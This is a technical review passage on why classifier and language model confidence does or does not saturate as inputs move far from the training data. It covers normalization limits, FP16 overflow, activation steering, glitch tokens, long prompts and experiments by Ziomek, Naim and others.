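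*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how normalization shrinks the other entries of a vector towards zero when a few entries dominate its length. The dominant entries keep nearly the same proportions from token to token, so the normalized vectors become nearly identical even when the tokens differ. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between the affected tokens approaches 1 after the layer that creates the large entries. In each of the seven models the paper examines, at least 98% of vocabulary items trigger the effect when they come first in a text. This is the same loss of information as on a ray, except that the growing part is a vector the model has learned to add.

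The large entries don't usually reach the readout. One or a few late sublayers add values of the same size and opposite sign, bringing the stream back to its normal range. A model can learn this cancellation because the entries are nearly the same every time. It can't cancel a growing embedding this way, because the subtraction would have to grow with α, and a sublayer with a normalized input has a maximum output.

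Sun and colleagues also trained language models with 7 billion parameters to see which designs produce these entries. The largest entry was 3,818 in the standard pre-norm model and 520 in a model that also normalized sublayer outputs, which was slightly better at language modelling. It was 153 in a model that used Dynamic Tanh instead of normalization.

Dynamic Tanh reduces a growing embedding to the signs of its entries, so its limit differs from RMSNorm's. In the worked example, (3, 4) becomes (1, 1), so the two logits are equal and confidence tends to 0.5. An embedding of (3, −4) would become (1, −1) and give class 1 a confidence of 0.98.

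### Numerical overflow

The limits assume exact arithmetic. The 16-bit format FP16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, and normalization sums the squares of the entries, so it overflows long before the entries themselves would. At a width of 768, the sum overflows once the root mean square of the entries exceeds 9.2.

Salmani, Trukhanov and Soloveychik (2024), in *SLaNC*, ran three Llama models on ordinary text from Wikipedia and changed only the number format in which RMSNorm adds up its squares. When the sum used FP16 instead of the 32-bit format FP32, perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, rose from 5.1 to 19.1 for Llama-2-7b and from 5.5 to 16.0 for Llama-3-8b. To fix this, they multiply the input of each normalization by a constant computed in advance from the weights and rescale ε to match. This keeps the squares in range without changing the output, because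 RMSNorm divides out the size of its input. With this fix, perplexity returned to within 0.001 of its FP32 value.

On a ray, the way the hardware handles overflow can decide the prediction. In the worked example, the sum of squares passes the FP16 limit at α = 51, when the stream is only (158, 204). There are three possible outcomes at α = 1,000:

- With exact arithmetic, confidence in class 2 is 0.637.
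- If the overflowing sum becomes infinity, as the usual standard prescribes, dividing by it turns both entries into zero. The logits are equal and confidence is 0.5.
- If the hardware substitutes the largest number it can represent, the divisor stops growing while the stream continues to grow. Confidence in class 2 is 0.99998.

In the last outcome, the model again behaves like a ReLU network, because normalization with a fixed divisor is a linear map. Beyond α ≈ 16,400, the stream's own entries overflow in FP16. Under the usual floating-point standard, the model then divides infinity by infinity and returns no valid prediction.

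Summing the squares in FP32 avoids these failures at any scale a user is likely to encounter. It doesn't help if the stream has already overflowed or if rounding has removed the small additions. BF16, another 16-bit format, has about the same range as FP32 but keeps only about two to three significant digits. Near 3,000 its representable numbers are 16 apart, so adding 5 to such an entry usually changes nothing. Rounding in BF16 can therefore erase the sublayers' contributions entirely, so that the model reaches its limit at a finite α instead of gradually approaching it. The Beam model keeps its entire residual stream in FP32 and converts each sublayer's output to FP32 before adding it.

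## What can "far from the data" mean when the input is text?

A language model reads tokens from a fixed list, so its input can't grow along a ray as the ReLU theorem requires. A prompt can still differ from the training data by containing tokens that were rare in training, random characters, an unfamiliar topic, or more tokens than any training text. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, so their effect on confidence has to be measured.

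### A finite set of prompts

Take a language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and room for 1,024 of them. The number of full-length prompts is

50,257^1,024 ≈ 10^4814

Shorter prompts add about 0.002% to this total. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats each possible token sequence in the context window as one state of a random process, so the process has finitely many states.

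With fixed weights, the model computes one set of logits for each prompt. Because there are finitely many prompts, there is a largest logit gap, so the model's highest possible confidence is below 1. This holds for any architecture, even an unnormalized stack of twelve SwiGLU layers. But nobody can find that maximum by trying every prompt, and having finitely many prompts doesn't guarantee that it is low.

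Some models accept prompts of any length in principle, so the set of possible prompts is infinite. Their logits are still bounded, even without normalization, provided that the position encoding doesn't add ever-larger vectors. The embedding table has finitely many rows, so the token embeddings are bounded, and attention and a continuous MLP turn bounded vectors into bounded vectors at every layer, however long the prompt is. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) uses the finite vocabulary to bound the attention scores in every layer.

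Language models can be overconfident even though the theorem does not apply. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) reports a preregistered study of commercial models, in which confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The excess was largest on difficult tests, and on easy tests the models were underconfident. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined the wording of answers and found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong ones. Answers without a hedge were still wrong 40.2% of the time, compared with 64.0% for answers with one. However, hedging is a different measure from softmax probability, because a model can word an answer firmly even when its logits are close together.

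*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that small models answering multiple-choice questions typically gave each token a probability above 0.999, even in wrong answers. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's example, in which Qwen 0.5B answered D with an entropy of zero but gave D, A, B, D and C in five samples. If D had a probability of 0.999, five samples would include three or more other answers about once in 100 million attempts. The samples probably came from different settings than the reported probabilities, such as a higher temperature, so the near-certain probabilities may depend on the settings too.

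### Scaling a token and scaling its embedding

The embedding layer is a lookup table, and someone who types text can only choose rows from it, not scale them. To write this mathematically, let x be a list with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, so that the token's embedding is Ex. The equation E(αx) = αEx holds for α = 2, but no prompt puts a 2 in that list. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a vector outside the table can't be converted accurately into a token.

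Someone with access to the model's internals can also give it vectors that are not token embeddings, such as a soft prompt, which is a short series of learned vectors. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) found that the five vocabulary words nearest to such a vector are closely related in meaning. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) examined soft prompts for six models and concluded that the nearest word does not show what a vector encodes.

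Soft prompts therefore affect predictions strongly without having to match any word. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) cites a finding that soft prompts lie outside the distribution of the vocabulary's embeddings. A vector can lie outside that distribution without being unusually long, because it can point in an unusual direction.

Suppose we multiply one soft-prompt vector by α in a pre-norm model and let α grow. Because the model predicts from a later position, the prediction converges to a limit that still depends on the text, as it does when any single token grows. Without normalization, confidence would normally tend to 1 if that later position attends to the vector.

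### Vectors added to the residual stream

Activation steering adds a vector αv to the residual stream at some layer to push the output towards a concept. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) first analyses a simplified model without normalization, whose logits are W(h + αv). As α grows, the probability concentrates on the tokens that v favours most. Unless several tokens tie, one token's probability approaches 1, as in the ReLU theorem.

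For a pre-norm transformer, their Proposition 4.1 gives a different limit. If v is added at every position, the logits tend to

W Norm(v)

whatever the prompt says. The reason is the same as for a growing input: αv eventually outweighs everything the layers add. For negative α, replace v by −v. The proposition requires v to be nonzero, and with LayerNorm v must also remain nonzero after centring.

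Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven language models with vectors for 12 concepts. Each vector was the average internal state over 500 responses that expressed a concept, minus the average over 500 that did not. The change in cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text levelled off at large strengths, as expected from the limit. In the simplified model, it would keep rising, because the correct token would keep falling further behind the favoured one. At a strength of 200, the ten most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, and "cardiovascular" and "patients" for medicine. Across models and concepts, a few tokens dominated the predictions at large strengths. The proposition alone doesn't imply this, because confidence at the limit can be high or low depending on v and the readout.

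The limit doesn't depend on the prompt or on the tokens the model has just written, so a model that always picks its most likely token would write the same one forever. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports something close to this. At steering strengths above 2, a model often repeated the word "Imagine". The steering vector had a noticeable component along the readout row for "Imagine". Removing the components along such problem tokens shortened the vector by only 1–5% but reduced the failure by 75–92%.

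Whether a strength of 2 or 200 is large depends on the length of the residual stream. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured this length at the layer where the vector was added, and found averages of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. A vector of length 200 is therefore nearly six times as long as the average stream in the Llama model, and about an eighth as long in the Qwen model.

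Strong steering also makes text less fluent and more repetitive, according to *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which rescales the steered vector to the length it had before steering. For large α, the rescaled vector tends to

‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

so its length is ordinary again, but its direction is still v. Rescaling keeps the later layers' additions from becoming negligible. It doesn't restore what the direction of h had encoded about the prompt.

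### Shared input and output embeddings

Some language models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as examples, and lists DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as models that use separate matrices.

In a model with a shared matrix, the limit along the ray has a simple form. Scale the embedding e of one token and read the prediction from that token's own position. With RMSNorm and a gain of 1, the logit of token k tends to

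√d · eₖ·e / ‖e‖

If all rows of the matrix have the same length, the scaled token itself has the largest logit, so the model predicts that token again. If the lengths differ, the model can instead predict a token whose row is longer and points in a similar direction.

The limiting confidence in the repetition depends on the row lengths. The table shows this for a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257, assuming that every other row is at right angles to e.

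| Length of each row | Gap between the scaled token and the rest | Limiting confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.3 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 11.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 13.9 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 27.7 | 0.99999995 |

This pull towards repetition also exists at ordinary scale. Text rarely repeats a token immediately, so the layers have to counteract the pull. Their outputs are bounded, so they can no longer counteract it once α is large enough.

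*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish et al., 2026) compares matrices shared between input and output with the separate input and output matrices of similar models. The shared matrices resembled the output matrices more than the input embeddings, because output gradients dominate early in training. This supports treating a shared embedding as a direction in output space. It does not test the repetition prediction, which would require scaling the embeddings.

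### Which inputs can be scaled

| Input | Is multiplying by α defined? | What limits it in practice | What undoes the scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No, a token is an entry in a list | Vocabulary and context length | Nothing to undo |
| Image patches | Yes, as brightness | The file's pixel range | Dividing each image by its own standard deviation, after subtracting its mean |
| Audio | Yes, as volume | The recording format's range | Setting every clip to the same loudness |
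| Time series | Yes | The sensor's range, if it has one | Normalizing each series by its own mean and standard deviation |
| Tabular numbers | Yes, but not for categories | Often only plausibility checks | Dividing each record by its own size, which is seldom sensible when columns have different units |
| Soft prompts | Yes | Nothing, unless training limits their length | Rescaling each vector to a fixed length |
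| Vectors added to the stream | Yes | The steering strength someone chooses | Rescaling restores the length but not the direction |

Preprocessing undoes the scaling only if it computes its statistics from the scaled input itself, so that α cancels as it does in LayerNorm. If a pipeline subtracts the training set's mean m and divides by its standard deviation s, the result is (αx − m)/s, which still grows linearly with α. This is common for tabular data, so a value typed in the wrong unit can reach the model hundreds of times too large. Clipping each column to its training range would limit the effect of such errors, but the model would then treat every extreme value alike.

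Audio models often take as input the logarithm of the power at each frequency. Multiplying the sound by α multiplies its power by α², so every entry in the input rises by 2 log α. Subtracting each clip's mean entry removes this shift. Even without that step, the input grows only logarithmically with α, so multiplying the sound by a million adds about 28 to each entry.

### Rarely trained tokens

Some vocabulary entries make a language model misread its input. In one example from *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a model asked about "fort awesome" described an icon library, but when the space was missing it described a fort-building game. *GlitchPatch* tested every vocabulary entry by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one of these tasks on 11.86% of its 248,320 entries, and Llama-3.1-8B did on 17.17% of its entries. These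 "glitch tokens" are defined by these failures rather than by how often they occurred in training, and the failure rates don't measure how confident the models were in their wrong answers.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured uncertainty in *GlitchMiner* by asking ten models to repeat tokens. In every model, the average entropy of the prediction was higher for glitch tokens than for normal ones. Two parts of their method favour this result. Their search looks for tokens with high entropy, so it is more likely to find uncertain failures than confident ones. They also count a token as normal only if the model repeats it correctly, and correct repetitions usually come with confident predictions.

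Confidence is also lower when the token a model has to produce is rare. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) grouped tokens by how often they occur and measured the confidence of LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Average confidence was 0.675 for the rarest group, tokens with 10 to 100 occurrences, which is still fairly high. It was 0.883 for tokens with more than 100,000. The groups are based on the token being predicted, so the result doesn't show how confident the model is after a rare token in the prompt.

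Glitch tokens are not far out along a ray. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) says that tokens become glitch tokens because they appear too rarely in training, and that the first known examples, in GPT-2 and GPT-3, clustered near the centre of the embedding space. Wu and colleagues note that glitch tokens often have unusually short embeddings. A short embedding means a small α, where the layers' additions can outweigh the token's own contribution.

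### Random strings

Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, compared the predictions of Gemma-2 27B, Qwen-2.5 32B and Llama-3.3 70B after meaningless and ordinary prompts. The measure is

1 − H / log V

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution and V is the size of the vocabulary. It is 0 when all tokens are equally likely and 1 when one token has all the probability. The average was 0.268 after random characters, 0.286 after nonsense syllables, and between 0.333 and 0.341 after real text, depending on the model.

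At face value, random characters make these models slightly less certain, but their predictions stay far from an even split. One reason to distrust the numbers is that the measure had a standard deviation of about 0.44 within a single generated text. For values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.3, the largest possible standard deviation is 0.46, which occurs only if every value is exactly 0 or 1. The models would thus have been almost completely undecided at most positions and almost certain at the rest, which is implausible for models that write fluent text.

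Temperature also had almost no effect on the transformers, although raising it normally flattens predictions. Both oddities would arise if the software had recorded blank logits at most positions, but the paper doesn't discuss this explanation. Each value also averages over about 500 tokens that the model wrote after the prompt, so it mostly reflects the model's predictions on its own text. A cleaner test would record the first prediction after each random string.

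### Prompts longer than the training texts

Long prompts affect attention in the opposite way to ray scaling. On a ray, the differences between attention scores grow, and attention settles on one position. In a long prompt, the scores stay bounded while the number of positions n increases. If no two scores differ by more than δ, no position can receive a weight above

e^δ / (e^δ + n − 1)

With δ = 10, this limit is 0.96 for 1,000 positions and 0.02 for a million. *Softmax is not Enough* proves that attention must therefore spread out as the input grows. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) reports that the output of attention varies less between random sequences as they get longer, and that this variation declines markedly in current frontier models too.

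Neither effect guarantees low confidence. If attention outputs become nearly the same for all long prompts, the model may make nearly the same prediction for all of them, but that prediction can be confident. A short vector can also lead to a confident prediction, because the final normalization scales it up to the usual length before the readout.

*Jet-Long* (2026) identifies a second cause of failure. Most open language models encode position by rotating queries and keys, and positions beyond the training length produce rotation angles that did not occur in training, which makes attention scores erratic. Performance on longer texts depends on the encoding. In *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), models trained on sequences of 512 tokens became much worse at predicting longer texts when they used rotations, sinusoidal position vectors or no position encoding. Models with ALiBi, which lowers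 attention scores in proportion to distance, stayed stable up to 32,000 tokens.

Retrieval can fail abruptly when the prompt is longer than the training windows. *Anti-Periodic Positional Encoding* (2026) trained small models on windows of 2,048 tokens and asked them to retrieve a fact from the prompt. At 2,048 tokens, the correct token's median rank among the predictions was between 2.5 and 6 for three encodings. At 3,072 tokens, it was between 8,436 and 9,547, while random guessing would give about 25,000. The attention weights in the layer responsible for retrieval became much flatter, with their entropy rising from 0.54 to 0.85 of the maximum. This entropy doesn't measure how flat the predicted probabilities were.

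Studies of long inputs usually report perplexity, which depends only on the probability of the correct token. In *Mask-Pattern Position Augmentation* (2026), LLaDA's perplexity rose from 2.58 at its training length of 4,096 tokens to 19.51 at twice that length. But high perplexity can come from either uncertainty or confident error. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1%, its perplexity is 100 whether it spreads the other 99% evenly over 99 tokens or puts it all on one wrong token. Its confidence is 1% in the first case and 99% in the second.

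*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) comes closer to a test. It evaluated Llama-2-7B on arithmetic problems in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, four times the model's training length, and compressed the positions to fit the range used in training. Compression reduced overall perplexity from above 100 to 15.38, but perplexity on the answer tokens was about 16. Guessing evenly among the ten digits would have given 10, so the model favoured wrong digits, put probability on tokens that weren't digits, or both. Only the full distribution would show how confident it was.

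Models can also do worse on long prompts that are within their supported length. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents, and all did worse with more text. Llama 3.3 70B invented answers about things absent from the documents in 41.67% of cases at the shorter length and 53.89% at the longer one. These rates count wrong answers, so they don't show whether the model's token probabilities fell as the errors increased.

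### Unfamiliar topics

Language models do react to names they have never seen. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) recorded the probability that ten models gave to a key word in different kinds of statement. The average was between 0.14 and 0.28 for true statements, but only about 0.02 for statements about invented entities. False statements about real things scored almost the same as true ones, between 0.14 and 0.26, so the measure tracks familiarity more than truth. It also doesn't measure confidence, because a model that gives an invented name a probability of 0.02 may be spreading the rest over thousands of words or giving most of it to one familiar alternative.

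*Absurd World* (2026) measured the entropy of answers from OpenAI and Google models to reasoning problems in which the rules of the real world were changed. Wrong answers often had higher average entropy than right ones, and models with higher entropy tended to score lower. The models' uncertainty therefore carried some information about their errors on unfamiliar material, but this comparison of right and wrong answers doesn't show whether entropy is higher on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones.

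*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) proposes a broader hypothesis, reporting that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often approach the best constant answer it could give without seeing any input. For next-token prediction, that constant gives each token its overall frequency in the training text, which would mean low confidence. The steering limit also doesn't depend on the prompt, but v determines it, so it needn't resemble those frequencies. *Exactness at Inference* warns that a plausible constant can be more dangerous than an obviously absurd prediction because people are less likely to suspect it.

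Fine-tuning can change a language model's default answer to unfamiliar inputs. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) summarises earlier work in which models defaulted to a hedged answer on such inputs, and the form of that answer depended on how the fine-tuning data had labelled unfamiliar examples. If those examples were labelled "I don't know", a model could assign high softmax confidence to the tokens of that sentence, even though the answer is an admission of ignorance.

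## What do experiments show when inputs leave the training range?

Ziomek et al. and Naim et al. tested regression models, so their experiments show how large predictions become outside the training range, not how confident a classifier would be. Two other studies recorded class probabilities, but only for inputs scaled up by at most a factor of two or for unfamiliar, unscaled inputs. None of the four studies measured a transformer classifier's confidence as inputs moved far along a ray.

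### Small ReLU networks with and without LayerNorm

Ziomek and colleagues first fitted networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units to a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola, each a function of one variable. The networks had LayerNorm before every hidden layer, only before the first, only before the last, or not at all. Outside the training range, the predictions of the network without LayerNorm continued in a straight line, following the trend at the edge of the data. The predictions of the networks with LayerNorm soon levelled off, and the position of the LayerNorm made little difference.

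If these outputs were differences between two class scores, the first network's confidence would normally approach 1, while confidence in the others would stop short of 1, possibly by very little.

They also computed the neural tangent kernel of untrained networks for pairs of inputs between −25 and 25. Without LayerNorm, the kernel's values kept growing with the inputs. With LayerNorm, the values soon leveled off, and the plot looked like a chessboard because a number far from zero can lie in only two directions, positive or negative.

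In their second experiment, Ziomek and colleagues used data on 45,730 proteins. The networks had to predict a measure of structural similarity from nine numbers describing each protein. They were trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on larger ones. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

| Model | R² on smaller proteins | R² on larger proteins |
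|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| LayerNorm before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| LayerNorm before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No LayerNorm | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.61 | 0.27 |

On the larger proteins, the squared error without LayerNorm was about 1.4 times the error with it. The network without LayerNorm also made more extreme predictions, as the theory suggests. But bounded predictions are not enough to ensure accuracy. XGBoost's predictions are also bounded, because each of its decision trees can return only finitely many values, and it did worst.

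In the third experiment, a network predicted people's ages from photographs of their faces. The training photographs showed people whom the dataset labels White, Black, Asian or Indian, and the test photographs showed people it labels "Others". A frozen image network turned each photograph into features for two trainable ReLU layers. R² on the test photographs was 0.47 with LayerNorm before only the first ReLU layer and 0.42 with LayerNorm before both. It was lower with LayerNorm before only the second, and lowest with none. The test photographs differed from the training ones in who appeared in them, not in the size of the input, so the experiment doesn't test the limit along a ray.

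Ziomek and colleagues caution that a stable prediction need not be correct. If the true relationship continues in a straight line, a network whose output levels off will be wrong. Their networks also lack the skip connections of a pre-norm transformer.

### Transformers that learn a rule from examples

Naim and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to continue a list of examples. For a straight line g(x) = a + bx, the prompt contains up to 40 pairs of x and g(x), followed by a new x (the query), and the model must predict g(x) for the query. Two pairs are enough to determine the line. The main model had 12 layers, 8 attention heads and a width of 256. In training, a, b and every x lay between −1 and 1.

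In the main test, x stayed in that range but the coefficients a and b came from a range up to ten times as wide. Ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line, is still exact. The table gives the mean squared error. Its last row, calculated from the test distribution, is the expected error of a model that always predicts zero.

| Model | Training range | × 2 | × 3 | × 5 | × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
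| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.1 |
| Retrained without final normalization | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 36.0 |
| Final normalization removed after training | 434 | 1,239 | 1,676 | 1,734 | 1,558 |
| Two layers of attention, no MLPs | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 6.26 | 39.2 |
| No attention and no normalization | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 2.27 | 7.77 | 41.9 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.44 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

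Part of the increase comes from the larger targets, but the standard transformer's error still rises from 0.00002 to 0.65 when it is divided by the average squared target. On this scale, always predicting zero would give an error of 1. Polynomials of degree 2 to 6 gave similar results.

The retrained model shows that the final normalization isn't the main cause of this failure. Doubling the final gain and keeping it fixed during training didn't help either, and the error at ten times the training range was 38.7. Removing the normalization from an already trained model is a poor test because the readout was trained on normalized vectors.

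The design of the test helps explain why retraining without the final normalization changed so little. Larger coefficients make the labels in the prompt larger, but the query stays between −1 and 1. In the pre-norm design that Naim and colleagues analyse, attention receives normalized label vectors, so it can add only a bounded amount at the query position, and the skip connection there carries only the query's own small embedding. The prediction therefore stays bounded as the labels grow, even without the final normalization. Removing that layer lets the prediction grow without bound only when the query itself grows.

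Normalization also discards information about the size of the labels. Once a label's embedding outweighs the constants that the model adds to it, normalization preserves little more than the label's sign, so the first attention sublayer receives nearly the same input for labels of 10 and 20. Consistent with this, when Naim and colleagues multiplied all the labels in a prompt by the same factor, the predictions grew by much less than that factor, with or without the final normalization.

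Two further experiments address this loss of scale. The first divided each prompt's labels by their own typical size and multiplied the prediction by that size afterwards. This reduced the error far outside the training range but raised it within the range from 0.000009 to 0.10. The second used a hybrid model, which worked much better, with an error of 0.0007 in the training range and 0.08 at ten times that range. Its transformer receives only the x values and turns them into features. A built-in ridge regression (a variant of least squares) then fits the labels to those features, so multiplying the labels by any factor multiplies the predictions by the same factor.

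Normalization can't be the whole explanation. The model without attention or normalization, which averages a learned summary of the examples and feeds it to an MLP, did about as badly as always predicting zero. A transformer trained on x between 0 and 1 also failed on x between −1 and 0, where the inputs are no larger in magnitude. These models had learned a rule that worked only for the kind of prompt they had seen in training.

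Models trained on a wider range fail farther out. When x and the coefficients ranged from −10 to 10 in training, the error on coefficients in that range was 0.49, compared with 27.1 for the original model, but the error on coefficients between −1 and 1 rose to 0.13. With a training range of −100 to 100, the errors were above 2,000 everywhere in the test. Naim and colleagues don't treat this result as an architectural limit, because the much larger targets also made training harder.

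### When the query grows

In a second test, the examples stay fixed and only the query grows. The predictions settle at two values, which vary between models. With small MLPs in place of the linear embedding and readout, the straight-line model approached −0.39 for large positive queries and 0.15 for large negative ones. For polynomials of degree 5, the two values were −2.39 and 1.68.

These limits lie well inside the range of the training targets, which for straight lines is −2 to 2. A user who sees a prediction of −0.39 for an enormous query therefore can't tell from that value that the model has stopped responding to the input. A transformer classifier's confidence could also level off at an ordinary value.

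Naim and colleagues also tested queries with ten numbers instead of one. The models had to learn a random network with 100 ReLU units and no biases, so the correct answer grows in proportion to the query along any ray from the origin. They moved the query in both directions along each of the ten axes, for 20 combinations of function and examples. The predictions again settled at finite values, which differed between axes and between the two directions of each axis. These results fit the limit derived for pre-norm models that read the prediction from the position of the growing input, where the direction of the embedding determines the prediction.

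Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to following a transformer's output along a ray to its limit. It supports the claim that the output settles, but it doesn't show where a classifier's confidence would settle, because the model was trained on regression, which doesn't push logits apart as training on class labels does.

Queries outside the training range also change the attention weights. To measure how many positions a head effectively uses, Naim and colleagues computed

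1 / Σⱼ aⱼ²

where aⱼ is the attention weight on position j. Equal weights on n positions give n, and all the weight on one position gives 1. With queries drawn from nine times the training range, the average over the first layer's heads was about 1.8. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 on just two positions would give exactly this number, although a full prompt has about 80 positions.

They then tried to make attention less concentrated by dividing its scores by a temperature. At ten times the coefficient range, applying a temperature of 2 to an already trained model left the error at 30.0, and making the attention weights almost equal raised it to 40.8. A model trained with the temperature from the start had an error of 30.4. Replacing softmax with each of four other attention rules gave errors between 28 and 38.

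These experiments don't show whether concentrated attention causes the failure on large queries. The measurement of 1.8 comes from scaling the query, but the experiments that smooth attention scale the coefficients instead. In those experiments, flatter attention doesn't repair the failure on large coefficients. Testing whether concentration causes the failure on large queries would require smoothing attention while scaling the query.

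### A classifier trained on scaled shapes

Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, scaled the input of a transformer classifier and recorded how its class probabilities changed. Each input was a point cloud, a set of 1,024 points on the surface of an object such as a chair, which the model classified as one of ten kinds of object. The model was small, with two layers, one attention head per layer, a width of 64 and no position vectors.

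During training, the model saw each object at several sizes between 1 and 1.5 times the original. The test used sizes between 1.5 and 2 times the original. Accuracy stayed high, and the model handled scaling better than the other changes tested this way, which included rotations, reflections and shifts. Santos-Escriche and colleagues compared the predictions for an object and its scaled copy using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence also limits how much confidence can differ between the two. If it is 0.01, no class's probability differs by more than about 0.07.

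Doubling the input is too small a change to test the ReLU theorem. On three of the four datasets that Hein and colleagues used, noise images typically had to be scaled by a factor of more than 8 before the network became nearly certain of a class. Santos-Escriche and colleagues also tested DeepSets, a network that processes each point with ReLU layers, adds up the results and applies more ReLU layers. The trained network is piecewise affine, so the theorem can apply to it, yet it also performed well on the scaled objects. Such a test therefore doesn't show whether a network's logits eventually grow without limit.

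Accuracy is an even weaker test than the change in probabilities. The paper's Lemma 3 covers a stack of attention layers without normalization, whose attention weights don't change with the input's scale. Multiplying the input by c multiplies every logit by c. As c grows, the predicted class stays the same, but the gaps between logits grow in proportion and confidence tends to 1, as in a ReLU network.

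Santos-Escriche and colleagues examined the trained models to find the source of this stability. When they removed the skip connections and MLPs, leaving only normalization followed by attention, the model became almost insensitive to scale. The only remaining error came from the input layer's bias, because a constant added before the first normalization doesn't grow with the input. In the full model, the skip connections added a second source of error. The second layer partly compensated for this because its attention outputs were longer than the vectors in the residual stream, which reduced the influence of the part that changes with scale. The first layer did not show this pattern.

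This compensation can't last along the whole ray, because the attention output is bounded and the embedding isn't. If the attention output is ten times as long as the embedding at the original size, the two could be about equally long at α = 10, and the embedding could be ten times as long as the attention output at α = 100. A model can learn to suppress the embedding's growing contribution over its training range, but the architecture doesn't keep it suppressed beyond that range.

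The forward pass in the paper has no final normalization, so the logits might even grow without limit. Whether they do depends on where the object lies. The model adds up its outputs over all the points, so the growing part of the gap between classes k and l is

α (wₖ − wₗ)·E Σⱼ xⱼ

where xⱼ are the points. If the points average exactly to zero, this term vanishes and the gap stays bounded. If they don't, the gap normally grows in proportion to α. Santos-Escriche and colleagues centre each object before scaling it, which removes most or all of this growth.

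Shifting an object away from the origin brings the term back, because the points no longer average to zero. Shifts were the hardest change for all the architectures tested. DeepSets did little better than guessing when it was trained on shifts of up to 1.5 units and tested on shifts of 1.5 to 3 units. The transformer's probabilities changed much less than those of PointNet, a network designed for point clouds. This test resembles the version of the ReLU theorem for lines that don't pass through the origin, but it again covers a short distance.

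### Drifting towards a constant guess

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* provides the main experimental evidence that networks can become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. It proposes the hypothesis that predictions on such inputs drift towards the best constant answer, which is the prediction that would do best on the training data if the network had to give the same one for every input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that prediction gives each class a probability of 10%.

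The experiments cover eight training datasets, seven of images and one of text. The unfamiliar inputs include corrupted photographs, sketches of the objects in ImageNet, and household objects in a different visual style. All the image models are convolutional networks, either ResNet or VGG. The only transformer, a compressed version of BERT called DistilBERT, classifies Amazon reviews. Its inputs are tokens, which cannot be multiplied by ever larger numbers as the proof requires.

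The study measures how unfamiliar a test set is by training a small model to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 means this model cannot distinguish the two, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. As the score rose, predictions moved closer to the best constant answer for all three kinds of training loss. Exceptions included adversarial images, which are images altered to mislead a network.

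In the proposed explanation, the network's internal vectors for familiar images lie mostly in the few directions that the next layer's weights amplify. Vectors for unfamiliar images fit those directions less well, so they get shorter as they pass through the later layers. The biases then dominate the output, and in a trained network the biases alone give something close to the best constant answer. Measurements on a small network for handwritten digits and on a ResNet for CIFAR-10 supported each of these steps.

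This doesn't contradict the ReLU theorem, which concerns what happens as the input keeps growing. Suppose a two-class ReLU network has a gap of 4α on a familiar image scaled by α, and 0.2α + 0.1 on an unfamiliar image scaled the same way. At α = 1, its confidence is 0.98 on the first image and 0.57 on the second, so it is properly unsure about the unfamiliar one. At α = 50, its confidence on the unfamiliar image is 0.99996. A weaker response to an unfamiliar image delays the growth in confidence but doesn't stop it. The paper's theoretical analysis considers only inputs of length 1 or less.

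The score can't show this growth either. Once the small model separates a test set perfectly, the score stays at 1 as the inputs move farther out. Sets of images at α = 10 and α = 10,000 could both score 1 even if the network is unsure about the first and certain about the second.

Ziomek and colleagues offer an explanation based on very wide ReLU networks. When the input has many dimensions, the neural tangent kernel is nearly constant until the input is fairly large, so predictions stay nearly constant too. They add that their condition for unbounded predictions rarely holds in high dimensions, because most pairs of training inputs are then almost at right angles. Random vectors centred on zero do tend to be almost at right angles, but raw images don't, because their pixel values are never negative.

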